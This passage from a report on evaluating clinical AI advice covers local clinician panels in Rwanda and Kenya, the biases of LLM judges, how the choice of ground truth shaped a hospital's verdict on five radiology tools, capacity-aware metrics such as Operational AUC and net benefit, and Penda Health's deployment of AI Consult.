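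A low kappa often means that an item is vague or that the raters were careless. When the item is about fit, it can also mean that the raters work in different places. Suppose engineers from two hospitals rate 100 patching plans, half of which need somebody on site at night. Hospital A has a night engineer, so its rater marks all 100 plans feasible. Hospital B has none, so its rater marks only 50 feasible. They agree on 50% of the plans, the rate expected by chance, so kappa is 0 even though neither rater made a mistake.

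To tell whether raters disagree because their workplaces differ, evaluators need at least two raters from each workplace, so that they can compare agreement within workplaces to agreement between them. If two engineers at hospital B agree with each other but not with the engineers at hospital A, the hospitals probably differ. If they disagree with each other, the item may be unclear, or they may work different shifts. Colleagues can also agree on the facts but disagree about how much downtime a patch is worth.

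Discussion between raters can correct a misreading, but it can also remove useful information. If hospital A's engineer persuades hospital B's engineer to mark a midnight reboot as feasible, the final scores will no longer show that the plan fails at hospital B. Evaluators should therefore keep the original ratings and the reasons for them.

### Local panels in Rwanda and Kenya

Two benchmarks from 2026 asked clinicians in the relevant country to score AI answers, and both included a criterion about local context. For the Rwandan benchmark, described in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 community health workers in four districts. These workers, who provide basic care with limited training, described typical cases and recorded 7,143 questions about them in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language.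 Nurses rejected recordings that were inaudible or lacked information a clinician would need, leaving 5,609.

Local general practitioners and senior nurses answered the questions, and so did five LLMs: Gemini-2, GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Meditron-70B. Six doctors from Butaro District Hospital then evaluated a random sample of the questions, comparing five AI answers and one human answer to each. They worked in two groups, each with two raters and a supervisor, and scored 11 criteria from 1 to 5. The raters discussed any difference of more than one point. The researchers dropped 18 questions on which the raters could not settle their differences, which left 401 in English and 105 in Kinyarwanda, 506 in total.

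In English, all five models beat the local clinicians on all 11 criteria, with average scores ranging from 3.99 for Meditron-70B to 4.56 for Gemini-2. Gemini-2 led the general practitioners by 0.83 points on average and by at least 0.38 on every criterion, including understanding of local context. In Kinyarwanda, Meditron-70B produced nothing usable. The other four models scored about 0.15 points lower than in English but still beat the clinicians.

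One published example shows what an answer with local knowledge can look like. A health worker asked how to help a 52-year-old woman who had become distressed during a commemoration of the 1994 genocide against the Tutsi. The clinician replied in a few lines that she might have post-traumatic stress disorder and needed a psychiatrist. Gemini-2 suggested calming exercises, offered supportive phrases in Kinyarwanda, and discussed the commemoration period and the legacy of Gacaca, the community courts that tried genocide suspects. It told the worker to find out which mental health services were nearby and ended by asking what resources the community had.

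Gemini-2's answer is more helpful and contains much more about Rwanda. But neither answer shows whether the woman could see a psychiatrist that week, and the evaluating doctors could not have known either. Their hospital is in Burera, outside the four districts where the health workers were based. They could judge whether advice suited Rwandan health care in general, but not whether it suited a particular health centre in Ngoma.

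The Kenyan benchmark had a similar design. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, started with 7,606 vignettes, or short written cases, from 145 nurses in three counties. They removed unsuitable vignettes and incomplete clinician responses, which left 5,107, and sampled 507 of these across 12 areas of nursing. The answers came from GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, MedGemma and o3, and from 51 Kenyan doctors, most of whom had less than a year's experience.

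Six family physicians who had practised in Kenya for 10 to 16 years scored the answers in pairs on 11 domains, without being told who had written them. For accuracy and expert-level knowledge, the doctors' answers averaged 2.76 out of 5, and the models' averages ranged from 4.25 to 4.73. The doctors did much better on contextual appropriateness, which covered regional, cultural and resource-specific factors. They averaged 4.33, and the best model, o3, averaged 4.86. The gap between o3 and the doctors was therefore about 2 points on accuracy but only half a point on context.

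Even the half-point lead may be partly due to the set-up. The prompt asked the models to answer as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya, use local guidelines and make their advice contextually appropriate. The doctors were told to advise a frontline nurse and did not see the scoring domains. Their median answer was 100 words long, compared with 377 to 1,015 for the models. A doctor who knows that nurses rarely have a certain test may leave it out without comment, whereas a model that explains the omission gives the panel reasoning it can reward. Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge that some of the doctors' low scores may reflect sensible allowances for limited resources.

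The two raters in each pair often gave different scores, with weighted kappas ranging from −0.10 to 0.55 depending on the domain and on who had written the answer. Some of these figures understate how well the raters agreed, because kappa can be close to zero when nearly every answer gets a 4 or a 5. If two scores differed by one point, the panel kept the lower one, so the final scores don't show whether the raters had different kinds of clinic in mind.

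### LLM judges compared with local clinicians

Panels like these are expensive. The Rwandan evaluators received about $9.17 per assessment. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers, and Rutunda and colleagues estimate that even at a tenth of that rate, checking one answer per worker every working day would cost over $13 million a year.

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs could do the checking by having five LLM judges score the answers that the six Rwandan doctors had evaluated. Each judge received the same 11-item rubric, four examples of human scores and an instruction not to favour long answers. The researchers counted a judge as matching the doctors on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

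They also combined the judges into "juries", which average the scores of several models. One jury weighted all five models equally, and the others used weights chosen to bring the combined scores as close as possible to the doctors'. The last column of the table shows, in points on the five-point scale, how much further each judge or jury was from the doctors' scores in Kinyarwanda than in English.

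| Judge or jury | Overall tendency | Criteria matched, out of 11 | Extra error in Kinyarwanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Close to the doctors | 4 | 0.05 |
| MedGemma | Lenient | 3 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5 | Harsh | 2 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Very lenient | 1 | 0.10 (uncertain) |
| GPT-OSS | Lenient | 0 | −0.13 (closer) |
| Best weighted jury | Mixed | 5 | 0.06 (uncertain) |
| Equal-weight jury | Mixed | 1 | About 0 |

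No judge matched the doctors on even half the criteria, whether GPT-5 had two matches or only the one reported in the paper's discussion section. The best jury gave Claude a weight of 0.45, Gemini 0.38 and MedGemma 0.16, and matched the doctors on only one more criterion than Claude did alone. Its weights were fitted to the doctors' scores for these same answers, so it might do worse on new ones. Changing the language hardly affected the equal-weight jury, but this consistency is not much use because the jury was equally far from the doctors in both languages.

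The judges did worst on demographic bias, where they gave nearly every answer a perfect score while the doctors thought some were biased. The judges did not have the same problem when scoring understanding of local context.

Length also influenced some AI judges far more than it did the doctors. When an answer was one standard deviation longer, the odds of a higher score were 1.2 times as high for the doctors and GPT-5, 2.57 times as high for Claude, and 3.38 times as high for Gemini. A judge that favors longer answers would tend to give a model a higher score for listing a plan for every possible hospital.

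The LLM judges agreed with each other more than the doctors did. The average kappa was 0.53 between two LLMs, 0.32 between two doctors and 0.22 between an LLM and a doctor. A hospital that checked only whether its LLM judges agreed could therefore mistake their shared habits for accuracy.

HealthBench's model grader matched physicians much more closely, but it checked yes-or-no criteria written for each case. A judge needs less local knowledge to check whether an answer mentions a particular drug than to rate its understanding of local context from 1 to 5. Whoever writes the criteria still has to supply that knowledge.

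### Could local guidelines close the gap?

The doctors and the LLM judges used the same rubric, so Williams and colleagues attribute the gap to what each evaluator brought to the task, mainly contextual clinical knowledge. They suggest giving an LLM judge this knowledge by adding Rwandan clinical guidelines, information about local diseases and worked examples with reasons to its prompt. They think this might well narrow the gap, but they did not test it.

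Local knowledge probably explains only part of the gap. GPT-5 scored more harshly than the doctors on 8 of the 11 criteria, and Gemini scored more leniently on 8. This seems to be at least partly because they use the five-point scale differently. Giving a judge a malaria guideline would not make it less strict about clear communication, but more examples of the doctors' scores might help.

A study from Nigeria suggests that an LLM judge can be harsher than physicians and still compare two plans usefully. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) asked physicians to rate the harm that care plans might cause, when health workers wrote them with and without an LLM's help. When GPT-5 rated the plans instead, it found far more harm overall but about the same small difference between the assisted and unassisted plans. A hospital might therefore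 trust an LLM judge to choose the better of two plans before trusting it to decide whether either is good enough.

Guidelines would help most with facts that hold across a country, such as the first-choice drug for malaria or the symptoms that require a referral. Even for those facts, Williams and colleagues note that guidelines are rarely comprehensive and that many poorer countries lack a full set.

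A guideline could also make a judge worse at assessing fit. Suppose the guideline is to send a patient to the district hospital, but the road is flooded, and the AI's advice is to start treatment at the health centre and phone the hospital. A judge that has the guideline but no report of the flood may mark this advice down. To assess advice about the pump server, a judge with a security manual would also need the roster, the head of nursing's decision and the reason for it.

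Evaluators could test the reply by giving the same LLM judge different amounts of information:

| What the judge receives | What it would show if the gap with local experts closed here |
|---|---|
| The rubric and more scored examples | The judge was using the scale differently |
| National guidelines as well | The judge lacked facts about the country |
| Current stock, rosters and referral options as well | The judge lacked facts about the workplace |

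The local experts would have to score the answers without seeing the judge's scores, and none of the test answers could appear among the examples. If the gap remained in every row, the experts might be using unwritten knowledge, or the judge might be misapplying the facts it had. Paired cases would help distinguish these explanations. If a drug is in stock in one version of a case but has run out in the other, the judge should score a recommendation to use it lower in the second version.

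### How ground truth changed the verdict on five tools

Even when local experts judge an answer, someone must still decide what they should compare it to. Ground truth is the set of labels that developers or evaluators treat as correct. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) reports on 11 months of observing managers in the radiology department of a large US hospital as they evaluated five AI tools that read medical images. The managers were radiologists or had medical training.

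All five tools had impressive published results. The bone-age tool, which estimates a child's skeletal age from a hand X-ray, had a reported accuracy score of 0.989 out of 1. The hospital then ran pilots using its own experts' judgments as the correct answers, and none of the tools met expectations.

| Tool | Developers' ground truth | Hospital's ground truth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Average of three pediatric radiologists | Average of two of its own pediatric radiologists | Went forward |
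| Brain tumor outlines | Outlines by one of four experts, approved by a neuroradiologist | Outlines by one senior neuroradiologist | Went forward |
| Chest X-ray triage | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists | Went forward |
| Breast ultrasound | Pathology, or a diagnosis at one-year follow-up | One radiologist's opinion in most cases, otherwise pathology or three-month follow-up | Unclear |
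| Mammograms | Biopsies within 120 days | One radiologist's opinion in most cases, otherwise pathology or three-month follow-up | Unclear |

For bone age and brain tumors, radiologists have several accepted standards that give different results. One manager wondered whether the bone-age tool had been trained on a different standard from the one the hospital taught its staff. If so, the same output could be right at the developers' hospital and wrong at this one. The new labels can't account for the whole drop in performance, because the images also came from different patients and machines.

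The hospital could also change what counted as correct by changing how it planned to use a tool. The chest tool moved urgent X-rays to the front of the queue. Before the pilot, the managers relabeled cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, from "abnormal" to "normal". This changed how many cases the tool was supposed to move forward, without requiring any radiologist to change a diagnosis.

Local ground truth was sometimes weaker than the developers'. The developers of the ultrasound tool had checked it against pathology or a year of follow-up, whereas the hospital relied mostly on one radiologist's opinion. This made managers uneasy because it can take a year or more to find out that a scan missed a cancer. When the tool and the radiologist disagreed, the hospital often could not tell from the pilot which was right.

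The managers eventually weighed each tool's errors against the hospital's existing practice. They took the tumor tool forward, although its outlines in the pilot had appalled them, because they thought their own way of measuring tumors was even worse. They accepted some false alarms from the chest tool because radiologists would still read every X-ray. They could not have made these judgements about fit from the accuracy scores alone.

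In a later article for managers, *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) recommend asking vendors how they chose their ground truth and comparing it with the best standard that experts use for the same decision. One of their examples is hiring, where a "successful" candidate could be someone who passes the interviews or someone who does the job well for years. Similarly, "good" advice about the pump server could mean advice that a security specialist endorses, that the head of nursing approves, or that staff carry out without harming a patient. An assistant could do well by any one of these standards and badly by the others.

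### What a panel cannot see in a written case

The Nigerian study also compared reviewers who had met the patients with reviewers who had only read about them. Health workers at two clinics in Kano wrote a care plan for each patient and revised it after feedback from an LLM. An on-site physician examined each patient separately and later rated both versions without being told which was which. For 59 of the patients, academic physicians from a university and teaching hospital in the same city also rated the plans, using the written notes and test results.

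The academic physicians found errors in 63.4% of the original plans, and in their assessment the LLM's feedback reduced this by 15.8 percentage points. The on-site physicians found errors in 93.2% of the original plans, and in their assessment the feedback reduced this by only 3.6 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. Both groups worked in Kano, so general knowledge of the area does not explain the difference.

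Much of the disagreement seems to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academic physicians expected more benefit from the extra care that the LLM recommended. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academic physicians, who had more training, may have understood the long-term risks better, or that the on-site physicians, who had talked to the patients, may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would succeed. The researchers chose these 59 patients because the on-site physicians had seen serious harm in the original plan or a large difference between the two versions, so the figures don't show how often such reviewers would disagree about ordinary patients.

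Even the on-site physicians did not see anyone carry out the health workers' plans, because for ethical reasons the physicians treated every patient themselves. The panels in Rwanda and Kenya saw only written cases. The Rwandan health workers were trained to include details such as the patient's age, sex and condition. A case like this can be complete enough for a diagnosis without mentioning whether the drugs are in stock. Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge that their vignettes may under-represent how clinicians adapt to drug availability, patients' costs and workload.

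A panel can judge whether advice is usually practical in a certain kind of clinic. Advice to send a child to the district hospital may deserve a 5 for contextual appropriateness and still be impossible to follow while the ambulance is being repaired. Adding raters would not help, because none of them would know about the ambulance.

Recordings of real consultations could capture details that a written summary might leave out, such as a patient's remark that she can't pay for transport. PATH, a global health nonprofit involved in both benchmarks, describes a Rwandan study that uses such recordings in *Assessing the Potential Utility of Large Language Models* (2025). An LLM analyses recorded conversations between health workers and patients, and the researchers compare both the LLM's and the health workers' referral decisions with an expert panel's consensus. But the study does not intervene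 in care, so the researchers can't tell whether a referral suggested by the LLM would have worked. That would require a trial in working clinics, like one that researchers have run in Kenya.

A hospital can do a smaller check itself. When the assistant gives advice, someone asks the person responsible for each step whether they could do it now, and the next day records which steps happened. For the pump server, the answer depends on the time of day. An engineer can say at four in the afternoon that restricting the connections would take half an hour, but no engineer is there to ask at seven.

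## Counting staff capacity in the score

Capacity is the number of recommendations that staff can act on in a given time. An engineer who needs half an hour to restrict the pump server's connections can finish four such jobs between 4 and 6 p.m. If the assistant recommends nine, five will wait until morning. Recommendations beyond capacity have no value that day, however good they are.

Most research on including staff capacity in a score concerns risk alerts, where a model flags patients and someone checks them. The calculations are easier for alerts than for written advice because every flag leads to the same kind of work.

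### Two models on one ward

A ward has 200 patients, 20 of whom are deteriorating. Model A flags 60 patients and catches 18 of the 20. Model B flags 12 and catches 9.

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients that a model flags, which is 90% for A and 45% for B. Precision is the share of flags that are right, which is 30% for A and 75% for B. If staff choose which flags to review at random, then

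expected catches = precision × the number of flags reviewed,

and the number reviewed can't exceed either the staff's capacity or the number of flags.

| Flags that staff can review | Expected catches with A | Expected catches with B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 12 | 3.6 | 9 |
| 30 | 9 | 9 |
| 60 | 18 | 9 |

Model B is better for a ward whose staff can review fewer than 30 flags, and model A is better if they can review more.

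The area under the curve (AUC), the usual score for comparing such models, doesn't account for the staff on duty. Most models give each patient a risk score, and the hospital flags patients who score above a threshold it chooses. The AUC summarizes performance over all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who is deteriorating gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who is not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

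A and B could be the same model with different thresholds. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (2026) tested a model that predicts deaths among intensive-care patients. To find 90% of the deaths in one dataset, the model had to flag 37 of every 100 patients, with a precision of 26%. At a stricter threshold, it flagged only 10 of every 100 and found 52% of the deaths, with a precision of 55%. A unit with 100 patients and time for ten reviews would therefore expect 5.5 correct flags among the ten it reviewed at the stricter threshold, but only 2.6 if it picked ten of the 37 flags at random.

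Staff could avoid some of this loss by reviewing the highest scores first. In *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a unit where staff either did urgent tasks first or took tasks in order of arrival. When staffing was tight, doing urgent tasks first cut their waiting time by about 13 hours per patient, compared with less than 2 hours when staff were plentiful. But staff often receive the flags one at a time or without the scores.

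### Requests competing for staff

Flags compete for staff time with checks that nurses make because a colleague is worried and with appointments that patients request themselves. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) modeled this competition in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*.

The model has *N* people and enough staff to serve *M* of them. A person without a flag requests the service with probability *p₀*, and a flag raises this probability by *Δ*. In a hospital, the "request" can be a clinician's decision to check on the patient. If more than *M* people request the service, the staff serve *M* of them, chosen at random. The aim is to serve as many of the people who need the service as possible.

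In one of the paper's examples, 100 people have probabilities of needing the service that are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so about 50 need it. The algorithm ranks them perfectly. Each person requests the service with probability 0.6 if flagged and 0.1 if not. The table applies these assumptions to services with 10 and 40 places.

| People flagged | Expected requests | People in need served, 10 places | People in need served, 40 places |
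|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 15 | 6.5 | 9.75 |
| Top 30 | 25 | 7.1 | 17.75 |
| Top 40 | 30 | 7.0 | 21 |
| Top 60 | 40 | 6.5 | 26 |

With 40 places, flagging the top 40 people leaves 10 places empty, which Chan and colleagues call underutilization, so the service should flag 60. With only 10 places, it should flag about 30, because people with less need take places from people with more, which they call cannibalization. Unflagged requests take up most of the places if the service flags too few people, and the extra flags go to people who are less likely to need help if it flags too many.

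The best policy follows from two calculations. To fill every place, the service has to flag a share of people equal to

(*M*/*N* − *p₀*) ÷ *Δ*,

which is (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.5 = 60% in the example with 40 places. It also has to find the share that makes the average served request most valuable, which is about 30% here. Chan and colleagues prove that, in a large system, the service should flag whichever share is larger.

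A threshold chosen only for how well it predicts, such as one that catches 90% of cases, flags the same share of people whether one nurse is on duty or five. According to the paper, such a threshold is generally best at only one level of capacity. The exception is a threshold that happens to flag the share of people that makes each request most valuable. That threshold remains best whenever places are scarce.

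A service that always flagged the top 40 would lose only about 1% of the achievable benefit if it had 10 places, but 19% if it had 40. In this example, leaving staff idle loses far more of the benefit than flagging slightly too many people.

### A capacity-aware version of AUC

AUC gives equal weight to thresholds that a hospital would never use. Chan and colleagues propose replacing it with Operational AUC (OpAUC), which scores each algorithm only at the thresholds that would be best for the capacity the hospital expects to have. If *ρ* is the capacity per person, *M*/*N*, and *f* is the best share of people to flag at that capacity, the formula is

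OpAUC = ∫ *ρ* × [*p₀* + *Δ* × *S*(*f*)] ÷ [*p₀* + *Δ* × *f*] d*μ*(*ρ*).

Here *S*(*f*) is the algorithm's sensitivity when the service flags that share, and *μ* describes how often each level of capacity occurs. The integral averages over those levels.

For the service with 10 places, the calculation needs only one level, *ρ* = 0.1. The top 30 people include 25.5 of the 50 who need help, so sensitivity is 51%. The fraction is (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.51) / (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 1.42, so a place is 1.42 times as likely to go to someone who needs it as it would be under random selection. Multiplying by 0.1 gives an OpAUC of 0.142, and 14.2% of the 50 people who need help is 7.1, the number in the table.

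A hospital needs more information to calculate OpAUC than AUC. It has to know how many patients staff can check on different shifts, how often they check patients without an alert, and how much an alert changes that. If it estimates these poorly, OpAUC, like AUC, can favor the wrong algorithm.

### The sepsis simulation

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas on records of 85,160 patient stays at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. The hospitals were considering alerts based on a risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A physician assistant would watch the flagged patients but could check only some of them during an eight-hour shift.

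The researchers compared a sepsis model from Epic, a company that sells medical-record software, with one they trained using XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Epic's model had the higher AUC, 0.826 against 0.806. In each simulated shift, one physician assistant covered 200 patients and could make between 10 and 100 checks. The physician assistant checked unflagged patients with probability 0.1 and flagged ones with probability 0.6.

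When the physician assistant could make only 10 to 30 checks, the ranking reversed. With each model at its best threshold, XGBoost led to timely treatment for an average of 13.1% more sepsis patients than Epic's model, and at most 22.8% more. XGBoost had higher sensitivity when the hospital flagged only a small share of patients, although Epic's model did better over the full range of thresholds. OpAUC correctly ranked XGBoost higher for this range of capacity, at 0.39 compared with 0.34 for Epic's model.

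The choice of threshold mattered more than the choice of model. Always flagging the top 20% or the top 40% of patients lost up to 40% of the benefit achieved with the best threshold. A hospital whose staff are already fully occupied would need about 67% more staff capacity to make up for a 40% loss.

The risk scores and sepsis cases came from real records, but the researchers simulated the staff's behavior. They chose the probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6 after consulting a clinician at the hospitals, and they assumed that every checked patient who needed treatment received it in time. Fixed thresholds still did badly at low capacity when the researchers sent some or all of the checks to the patients with the highest scores. Nobody has shown that switching models would save lives at these hospitals, and the researchers don't recommend their XGBoost model for clinical use.

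The reversal also involved two models with similar AUCs. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* (2021) compared models that predict which patients will return to hospital, in a simulation where staff had limited time to prevent those returns. A model with an AUC of 0.854 led to much larger savings than one with an AUC of 0.728. A hospital can reasonably use AUC to reject a much weaker model, but it should consider its staffing before choosing between two close ones.

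### Net benefit with limited staff

Counting catches treats needless reviews as free. Net benefit, a measure that Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, subtracts a penalty for them. *Validation of the Toronto recurrence inference using machine-learning for post-transplant hepatocellular carcinoma*, a study of patients with liver transplants, uses the standard formula:

net benefit = true positives / *n* − (false positives / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*).

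True positives are correct flags, false positives are needless ones, and *n* is the number of patients. The threshold probability *t* is the lowest risk at which acting on a flag is worthwhile. If clinicians would review a patient with a 10% risk but not one with a lower risk, each false positive has a weight of 0.1 / 0.9, so nine needless reviews cancel out one correct flag.

The next table applies this weight to the ward. Its figures are for all 200 patients together, so they show catches minus the penalty.

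| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Staff review every flag | 18 − 42/9 = 13.3 | 9 − 3/9 = 8.7 |
| Staff review 10 flags at random | 3 − 7/9 = 2.2 | 7.5 − 2.5/9 = 7.2 |

Ordinary net benefit assumes that staff act on every flag, so A scores higher. Raising the penalty for needless reviews would eventually put B ahead. At a threshold probability of 25%, where three needless reviews cancel out one catch, A scores 4 and B scores 8. But a higher penalty counts every needless review more heavily, while a limit on staff time has no effect until it is reached. A ward with time for ten reviews can do the tenth as easily as the first but can't do the eleventh.

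Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, extended the measure to cover such limits. Their "realized net benefit" is the net benefit that remains under a constraint, and a hospital can calculate it before using the model to guide care. In one example, a model recommends patients for intensive care, but only three beds are free, which the researchers call an absolute constraint. If the hospital can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk, the constraint becomes relative. The hospital recovers some of the lost benefit, but each needless admission costs more.

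The hospital with the pump server might also have a relative constraint, if it can pay an engineer to come back at night. That would be worth doing for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, but not for every patch with a 24-hour deadline.

Counting capacity can also show what a hospital should change. *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice* (Jung, Kashyap and colleagues, 2020) examined a Stanford model that identified patients at high risk of dying within a year, so that doctors could talk to them about the care they wanted. About nine patients a day were admitted to the service. In simulations, having time for one such conversation a day gave just under half the benefit of having unlimited time, and having time for five gave almost all of it.

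Many patients also went home before the doctors and the family could meet. With three conversations a day, an average of two days to complete each one, and 10% of patients ruled out for reasons such as having declined earlier conversations, the hospital got about 65% of the best-case benefit. This rose to 76% if an outpatient clinic completed half of the missed conversations. Adding the clinic produced more benefit than adding one more daily conversation in the hospital, whatever the hospital's starting capacity.

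### Stanford's test before deployment

Stanford Health Care uses this kind of analysis to help decide which AI systems to adopt. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford assesses whether a model is fair, useful and reliable (FURM). The assessment combines a simulation of the workflow, including staff capacity, with financial projections and interviews about ethical concerns. A committee of hospital and medical-school leaders then decides which projects go ahead.

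The simulation tool is called APLUS, and its *Tutorial (PAD)* applies it to screening for peripheral artery disease, which narrows the arteries in the limbs. In one version of the workflow, a team of nurses reviews each day's predictions and can follow up with a fixed number of patients. In the other, a doctor gets an alert while seeing the patient. In both, a specialist can see only two referred patients a day.

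In the tutorial's example settings for the doctors' workflow, a doctor reads the alert with probability 0.8 and then orders a test with probability 0.95. If the result calls for a specialist, the patient completes the follow-up step with probability 0.8. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.61, so about four in ten patients who need the specialist are lost before the specialist's schedule limits access. The tool also assigns a value to each outcome. For a patient with severe disease, for example, surgery counts as 0.68 of a healthy year and no treatment as 0.6.

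By 2024, Callahan and colleagues had completed the first stage of the assessment for six projects, and two of them, the artery screening and a tool for documentation and billing codes, had moved towards implementation. A model to keep cancer patients out of the emergency department did not advance because it would have been too expensive to have full-time nurses contact about 700 patients a year. The committee also turned down a heart-attack screening model because it would have affected only about 150 patients a year. Accuracy scores don't include staffing costs or patient numbers.

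Stanford still uses the assessment, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026). It no longer assesses everything, though. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford wields a ‘FURM’ test on AI*, Nigam Shah says that a tool for transcribing meetings, for instance, wouldn't need an assessment. He also says that a model for advance care planning, the kind of conversation Jung and colleagues studied, has improved care for about 6,700 patients. Without a comparison group, this figure can't show how much of the improvement came from the model or whether the capacity estimates were accurate.

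### From alerts to written advice

Staff time is the easiest part to carry over to written advice. A hospital can ask its engineers how long each step takes, time a few examples, and compare the total with the hours on the roster. Security teams can estimate their workload the same way. The hospital should count each role separately, because a reboot that takes an engineer 20 minutes may create two hours of work for ward nurses if they have to set every pump by hand.

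Written advice also takes time to read, so a longer list can leave staff less time to act on it, even if every item is correct. Suppose two engineers have 180 free minutes between them, and each recommendation takes 10 minutes to read and check and 50 minutes to carry out. If the assistant makes three recommendations, the engineers can finish all of them. If it makes twelve and they read the whole list before choosing, they have 60 minutes left, enough to carry out only one.

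Some of the alert measures don't work for advice. Precision can still be measured if experts judge each recommendation, but measuring sensitivity requires a complete list of the good recommendations an assistant could have made, which nobody has. Recommendations also depend on each other. Restricting the server's connections may be useless if nobody tells the ward, so an evaluator can't always add up the value of separate steps.

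The value of advice is the hardest part to estimate. For the conversations about end-of-life care, Jung and colleagues measured value by patients' health care costs in the six months after discharge, because a trial had provided those figures. They acknowledge that this doesn't capture the real goal, care that respects the patient's wishes. For open-ended advice, there may be no trial. When Stanford considered using GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages, Callahan and colleagues did only a partial assessment focused on ethics and considered a usefulness estimate unnecessary.

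Stanford's chief medical information officer, Christopher Sharp, said in a webinar that the hospital separates "hard value", such as shorter stays or relief where demand exceeds capacity, from "soft value". Stanford uses AI to write up patient visits because it believes the visits are better, even though this doesn't let doctors see more patients. Advice can have both kinds of value, and putting a dollar figure on the soft kind would make the total look more exact than it is.

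Evaluators can avoid setting a price by asking local experts which recommendations they would carry out first. The evaluators then go down the assistant's list in order until the available minutes run out, and count how many of the experts' top choices staff would complete. An assistant would score well if it put the network restriction first, but not if it put it ninth. The experts' ranking doesn't show how much better one choice is than the next, so the experts should also mark any step that staff must do the same day.

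This score treats the roster as fixed, so it would undervalue advice to change the roster. A proposal for an on-call rota might take an hour to write and prevent nothing tonight, but it could make every later patch easier to install. Evaluators who use a separate challenge score should count that proposal there and judge it over months instead of a single shift.

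## What happened when clinics used AI advice

Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, took part in two large studies of an AI tool called AI Consult. The tool reads what clinicians type into the record system and comments on it. One study measured errors in patients' records, and the other how often treatment failed. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe on their own after three years of training and an internship.

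Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch a problem she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started the child on medication. The referral was medically right, and it fit the organization because Njeri had a specialist to send the child to.

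### From a button to a traffic light

Penda introduced the first version of AI Consult in February 2024. Clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and many didn't when they felt sure of a diagnosis. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use of AI Consult grew from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Clinicians mostly liked the advice, but said it sometimes named medicines they couldn't get in Kenya or tests that clinics like theirs rarely do. It also differed slightly from Kenyan protocols, for example on giving fluids to dehydrated patients.

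The most direct ratings of fit from Penda come from a review of this first version, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). Doctors practising in Kenya assessed 1,469 consultations. In 1,153 of them (78%), the reviewers saw no social, cultural or resource constraint that the advice needed to address. Of the other 316, they judged the advice fully adapted to the constraints in 309 and not fully adapted in 7.

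A success rate of 98% provides little information about constraints that nobody had recorded, and the same is true of the written cases in Rwanda and Kenya.

Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of these consultations. The researchers counted them as acting on 58% of the harmful recommendations but only 22% of the beneficial ones. Part of this gap may come from how the reviewers classified harm. In many of the most serious cases, the AI endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes, so the clinician could "follow" the advice by doing nothing. The researchers also think that a few suggestions of unavailable drugs or tests made clinicians trust the rest less. If so, counting the poorly fitting suggestions understates the damage they do.

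The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. The record system has separate fields for the patient's complaint, the clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. Each time the clinician finishes a field and moves on, the system sends the record so far to GPT-4o, which returns a color, a reason and a suggested action.

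- **Green** means no concerns and appears as a check mark.
- **Yellow** means a moderate concern and appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore.
- **Red** means a possible danger to the patient and opens a pop-up. The clinician has to acknowledge it but can then leave the decision as it is.

The model's instructions describe Penda's clinics, summarize the relevant guidelines and give examples of each color. Penda's staff also changed the tool repeatedly after watching colleagues use it.

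| What staff noticed | What they changed |
|---|---|
| Advice that arrived as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory came too late, because the clinician had already explained the plan | The tool now checks each field as soon as the clinician leaves it |
| The tool asked for tests the clinics didn't have | They revised the instructions and alert thresholds |
| Red alerts demanded a more detailed medical history than Penda's clinicians usually record | They made the threshold for history more lenient, but kept red alerts for missing vital signs |
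| Clinicians waited in case an alert was on its way | They added the green check mark |
| The tool slowed down when many clinicians used it at once | They rewrote the code, and the average response time fell below three seconds |

Most of these changes improved fit without changing the medical content. The more lenient threshold for history is harder to judge. Korom and colleagues say the alerts were not unreasonable, but acting on all of them would have required too large a change in how clinicians document visits. Penda may have been right to avoid overloading its staff with alerts, but it also lowered the tool's standard to match existing practice.

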